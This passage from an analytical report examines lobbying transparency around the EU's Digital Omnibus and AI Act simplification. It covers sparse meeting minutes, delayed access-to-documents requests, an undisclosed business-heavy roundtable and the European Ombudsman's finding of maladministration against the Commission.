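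This explanation has support outside the technology industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, recommended in *Digital Omnibus* that the deadlines depend on when the standards are available and reflect the capacity of notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain products before sale. The Commission's original mechanism, which tied the start date to the standards, fits this reasoning.

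Late technical standards are a good reason to postpone a deadline, but not to change what companies must do after it. The Commission also proposed changing the duty to register certain AI systems in an EU database, though companies can register without a technical standard. The Commission needs a different argument for changes like that, such as cost, and industry lobbying is a more plausible influence on them than on the delay.

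National governments were also pushing for simpler digital rules. Poland made this a priority when it chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, citing innovation and the burden on small firms, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). France supported the effort too, and on the eve of the proposal Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he hoped for a "big bold step", according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). The Commission was also under pressure from the United States, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application*, but the Commission insisted that its changes to the AI Act were minor.

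Government pressure is hard to separate from corporate lobbying, because companies lobby governments as well. Siemens, the German industrial group, was among the companies that lobbied hardest to loosen the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. In April 2026, Germany asked for special treatment for industrial products under the act. That would have suited a company like Siemens, but Germany has many manufacturers and could have taken the same position without hearing from Siemens.

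Other governments resisted the Commission's plan. The Council's first compromise text, in January 2026, already scaled it back, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act*. When ministers met in Cyprus on 30 April, a week before the final deal, Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the countries opposing one of the proposals under discussion. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said Spain was "in favour of simplification, but not deregulation", as Agence Europe's *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement* reported. López was defending the AI Act against the simplification programme, which Dombrovskis had defended in almost the same words.

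In February 2026, Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* objected to the choice of Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP, as a rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through Parliament. Salla was Meta's head of EU affairs from 2020 to 2023 and lobbied the EU on privacy rules. Meta, which by the organisation's count has been fined €2.6 billion for GDPR violations over five years, would benefit from a weaker law. A former lobbyist may still reach an independent view. On the part of the Digital Omnibus still under negotiation, Salla now has more direct influence over the text than Dombrovskis does.

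## Minutes, document requests and meetings missing from the register

In spring 2025 some of the minutes that Dombrovskis's office published were only a sentence or two long. Hoedeman (2025), in *Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, counted between 21 and 39 words in the minutes of each of four cabinet meetings:

- 29 April: Mirzha de Manuel and BusinessEurope, on the agreement between the EU institutions about how they make law;
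- 29 April: Nicolò Brignoli and the European branch of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, on simplification;
- 7 May: Michael Hager and the European Round Table for Industry, on simplification;
- 7 May: Michael Hager and BusinessEurope, on simplification.

It is hard to fit the positions and conclusions that the rules require into 39 words when the subject is as broad as "simplification". If an association raised the AI Act at a meeting like this, the minutes might not mention it.

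Four meetings are a tiny sample of the hundreds the office has held, and Hoedeman may have picked them because their minutes were so short. But Paul Schreiber of Reclaim Finance had made the same complaint in February 2025, in a request published by AsktheEU. He wrote that the notes named a general topic and left out the industry's demands and arguments. This criticism is less fair to Dombrovskis than it looks, because only five of the 17 meetings on Schreiber's list took place after the duty to publish minutes began in January 2025. One of the five was with AmCham EU, whose own account is longer than any of the four sets of minutes Hoedeman examined.

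### What the document requests produced

Anyone who wants more than the minutes can make an access-to-documents request under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the applicant can ask it to reconsider by filing a confirmatory application, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman.

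Hoedeman went through most of these steps to get fuller notes of the four meetings:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Hoedeman files the request |
| 19 June | The Commission misses its first deadline |
| 10 July | The Commission registers Hoedeman's confirmatory application |
| 1 August | The Commission extends the new deadline to 25 August |
| 25 August | The extended deadline passes, and the Commission gives no new date |
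| Late September | Hoedeman threatens to complain to the Ombudsman unless a reply arrives by 2 October |

The Commission sent a reply with five attachments only after this threat. Hoedeman has not said on AsktheEU whether the attachments include fuller notes, and the published correspondence does not show what any of the three organisations asked for. The Commission blamed the delay on "internal consultations", a weak excuse for a request about four meetings.

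Schreiber's larger request covered meetings with three commissioners, and AsktheEU lists it as partially successful. The Commission missed its extended deadline of 31 March 2025, and Schreiber filed a confirmatory application in April. The Commission later closed that application, saying it had replied on 20 May. Schreiber answered that no reply had arrived, and the economic department then sent 14 files about the meetings with Dombrovskis and his cabinet.

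Judging by their names, these files mostly came from lobbyists: requests for meetings, an invitation from a family-business association, a letter from the German industry federation BDI and a German foundation's paper on cutting bureaucracy. None is labelled as minutes. The release on Séjourné's meetings did include minutes, of meetings with two French business federations. It also included the proposals for the omnibus that German insurers sent before their meeting on 24 January.

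Papers like the insurers' proposals are better evidence than a subject line because readers can compare their wording with the Commission's text. But they give only the lobbyist's side, and readers need an official's note to learn how Dombrovskis or an adviser responded. The regulation gives access only to documents that exist. If the cabinet wrote nothing beyond the short published minutes, even a prompt and complete reply to a document request would add little.

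### The roundtable of 6 February 2025

Some meetings never appear in the register because of an exemption for direct and specific Commission requests for facts or expertise. When it applies, the Commission does not have to publish the meeting or its minutes, and it may meet unregistered organisations. The exemption is reasonable when an official needs figures from a small manufacturer or a university laboratory, which should not have to register as a lobbyist first. But it also lets the Commission collect the views of large companies without telling the public whom it heard.

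Kergueno and colleagues argue that the Commission used the exemption as a loophole for its roundtable on Omnibus I, held on 6 February 2025, less than three weeks before the proposal. The Commission did not publish the agenda, the list of participants or the minutes. Transparency International EU eventually obtained the list, which has 110 organisations. At least two-thirds represented business, and 13 described themselves as NGOs. Twelve were not in the Transparency Register, and the list identifies one participant only as a "grocery retail company".

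The roundtable probably does not fit the exemption. *Commission means business* (Brunetti, 2025) reports that companies were going to tell Dombrovskis which provisions they wanted revised. A company is supplying data when it says how much a reporting rule costs, but it is lobbying when it says the rule should go. The two are hard to separate in a single conversation, which is a reason to publish the whole meeting.

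The participants were also far from a cross-section of Europe. Leaving aside EU-level associations, they came from only 12 of the 27 member states. The absence of the other 15 partly explains why American-linked organisations outnumbered those from more than 22 member states. More tellingly, the participants make up about 0.5% of all registered organisations but account for more than a tenth of the Commission's published lobby meetings since December 2024, and most already had other ways to reach the Commission.

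Trade unions and environmental groups immediately criticised two days of closed talks weighted towards business (Hodgson, 2025, *Unions slam ‘rigged’ talks on EU plans to streamline sustainability reporting*). Isabelle Schömann of the European Trade Union Confederation estimated that civil society and unions made up about a fifth of the participants, according to Agence Europe's *Interest representatives air grievances to European Commission over Omnibus initiatives*. She and several NGOs also complained that they had to comment on the omnibuses before the Commission had told them what the proposals would contain.

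Transparency International EU got the list of participants in July 2026, 17 months after the event. Artibani (2026) filed the organisation's request on 10 February 2026, so the Commission was not responsible for the whole delay. The Commission released the agenda and minutes within two weeks. But according to Artibani, it had removed the participants' names from the agenda without marking or justifying the deletion, even though the media had published the original a year earlier. The organisation had to file a confirmatory application and wait four more months for the official list.

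Keepe, a journalist for Follow the Money, had requested every document about the roundtable much sooner, less than two weeks after it took place (*Meeting Dombrovskis and stakeholders omnibus proposal*, 2025). The trade department missed its 14 March deadline. AsktheEU lists the request as partially successful, but the correspondence there ends with Keepe asking when to expect an answer.

The roundtable concerned sustainability reporting and supply-chain due diligence, not the AI Act. Brunetti wrote that finance and energy were especially well represented on a leaked list of invitees, and named TotalEnergies, ENGIE, ENI, Moeve, ExxonMobil and PepsiCo, none of which is a technology company. A technology company may still have been among the 110 participants, since large ones also have to report on sustainability, but its attendance would not show that it lobbied on AI.

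### Reality checks on digital law

The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, held five reality checks for the Digital Omnibus in September 2025, two months before the proposal. They are much more relevant to the AI Act than the February roundtable. Dombrovskis's cabinet coordinates reality checks across the Commission, but his register would not list these five.

On 16 October Vranken, another Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner, asked DG CNECT which organisations had attended. The department had to consult other departments, so it extended its deadline from 6 to 27 November, eight days after the proposal's planned date. Vranken objected that the law allows extensions only in exceptional cases, such as very long documents, and that the public needed to know before the package was proposed whom the Commission had consulted. DG CNECT then replied with four attachments, and Vranken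 thanked it for the "quick follow-up".

The Commission answered a request about these workshops only after a campaigner had learned of them, asked for the names and contested a delay. The correspondence itself does not list the organisations that attended, so it does not show whether technology companies dominated the workshops.

Other reality checks are better documented. Cann (2025) requested documents about them in *Commission's 'reality check' workshops*, and in July 2025 the Commission's secretariat-general released its guidance on running them, its plan for future ones and participant lists from workshops on subjects including cosmetics, fertilisers, medical devices, pensions and defence. One list, from the financial services department, is dated 5 February 2025, the day before the roundtable. Cann waited less than seven weeks for it. The Commission can evidently release such lists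 without much difficulty, and the exemption does not stop it from publishing them on its own initiative.

### The finding of maladministration

In April 2025 civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the Commission had prepared Omnibus I. She examined the complaint together with two others, on migrant smuggling and farm policy, and on 25 November found procedural failings that together amounted to maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covers much more than who was invited to meetings.

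The Commission's rules normally require an impact assessment, which studies the options and their likely effects, and a public consultation of at least 12 weeks. The Commission skipped both for Omnibus I, citing urgency, which its rules did not define. The only record of the decision that it could show Anjinho was an email from a deputy secretary-general, which gave no reason. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, to comment on the draft, although even the fast-track procedure normally allows 48 hours.

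Anjinho also found that the Commission could not explain how it had chosen the participants for the February events or ensured a balance among them. Most of those invited were from industry. The lack of an explanation is a stronger criticism than the industry majority alone, because the Commission might have been able to defend a list dominated by business if it had had a method for choosing participants.

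The Commission told Anjinho that the deputy secretary-general had consulted Dombrovskis's cabinet before sending the email. As simplification commissioner, Dombrovskis also approves exemptions from impact assessments and consultations. The complainants later questioned whether he could be impartial when a proposal is his own, because the rules do not name anyone else to decide.

He signed the European Commission's reply in February 2026. In it, the Commission points out that large companies were due to start reporting for the 2025 financial year, and that governments had to write the due diligence rules into national law by July 2026. An impact assessment takes over a year on average, so the Commission could not have finished one in time. A spokesperson had already said in July 2025 that the Commission acted "quickly to avoid unnecessary delays and additional costs", according to Agence Europe's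 *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification*.

The Commission also maintained that it had consulted widely. Besides the February events, it cited a call for evidence in late 2023, meetings with stakeholders in 2024, and letters and papers from organisations. Anjinho replied that these earlier exercises were about simplification and reporting in general, so some organisations may not have realised that their own concerns were at stake. The complainants said the 2023 call did not cover the due diligence law.

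The Commission had a fairly good reason to hurry with the reporting rules, which companies were about to apply. Its reason was weaker for due diligence, because the first companies did not have to comply until July 2027. The Commission could have asked legislators to postpone the deadlines and then consulted on the cuts. It told Anjinho that it had to propose the delay and the cuts together, because a longer process would have left companies uncertain about their duties. That uncertainty is a real drawback, but the Commission did not publish any comparison of it with the drawbacks of consulting less.

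The reply's least convincing argument is that Parliament and the Council must have considered the evidence sufficient because they had adopted the proposals or were close to doing so. Legislators can vote for a proposal because they agree with its aims, even if the evidence is thin. However, Anjinho judged the procedure and deliberately left the quality of the evidence to the legislators, so the finding does not establish that business lobbying produced Omnibus I. The inquiry also did not cover the Digital Omnibus.

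### What the 2026 revision would change

The Commission set out its new approach in April 2026, in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). Anjinho closed the case two months later, welcoming the overall response but doubting that the changes would be enough. The main points come from the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026):

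| Subject | The Commission's plan | Anjinho's remaining concern |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Four factors: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and "political context" | "Political context" is too vague and could cover any political priority |
| Exemptions | Departments must justify their requests, and the Commission will record and explain its decisions | The plan seems to leave out orders from the top, such as the one on Omnibus I |
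| Consultation | A call for evidence becomes the main tool in urgent cases, with reality checks as an option | The call comes before the Commission has worked out its options, and reality checks may not be balanced |
| Evidence | A document with minimum contents, at most three months after the proposal | This may be too late for public debate |

A call for evidence would be more open than the February roundtable, because organisations could contribute without an invitation. But they would be commenting on a rough plan, while those invited to a later reality check could discuss something closer to the actual proposal. The Commission also promised in its February reply that the evidence document would summarise what stakeholders had said. The April paper no longer mentions this summary, from which readers could have learned what participants in closed events had asked for.

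Environmental groups warn that the paper on the revision "risks entrenching political shortcuts" (EEB, *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?*, 2026). At a debate with Dombrovskis on 23 September 2026, the European Economic and Social Committee supported simpler rules but asked for stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny (EESC, *Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026). The revision was still under way in October, so the Commission could still require its departments to publish who attends a reality check.
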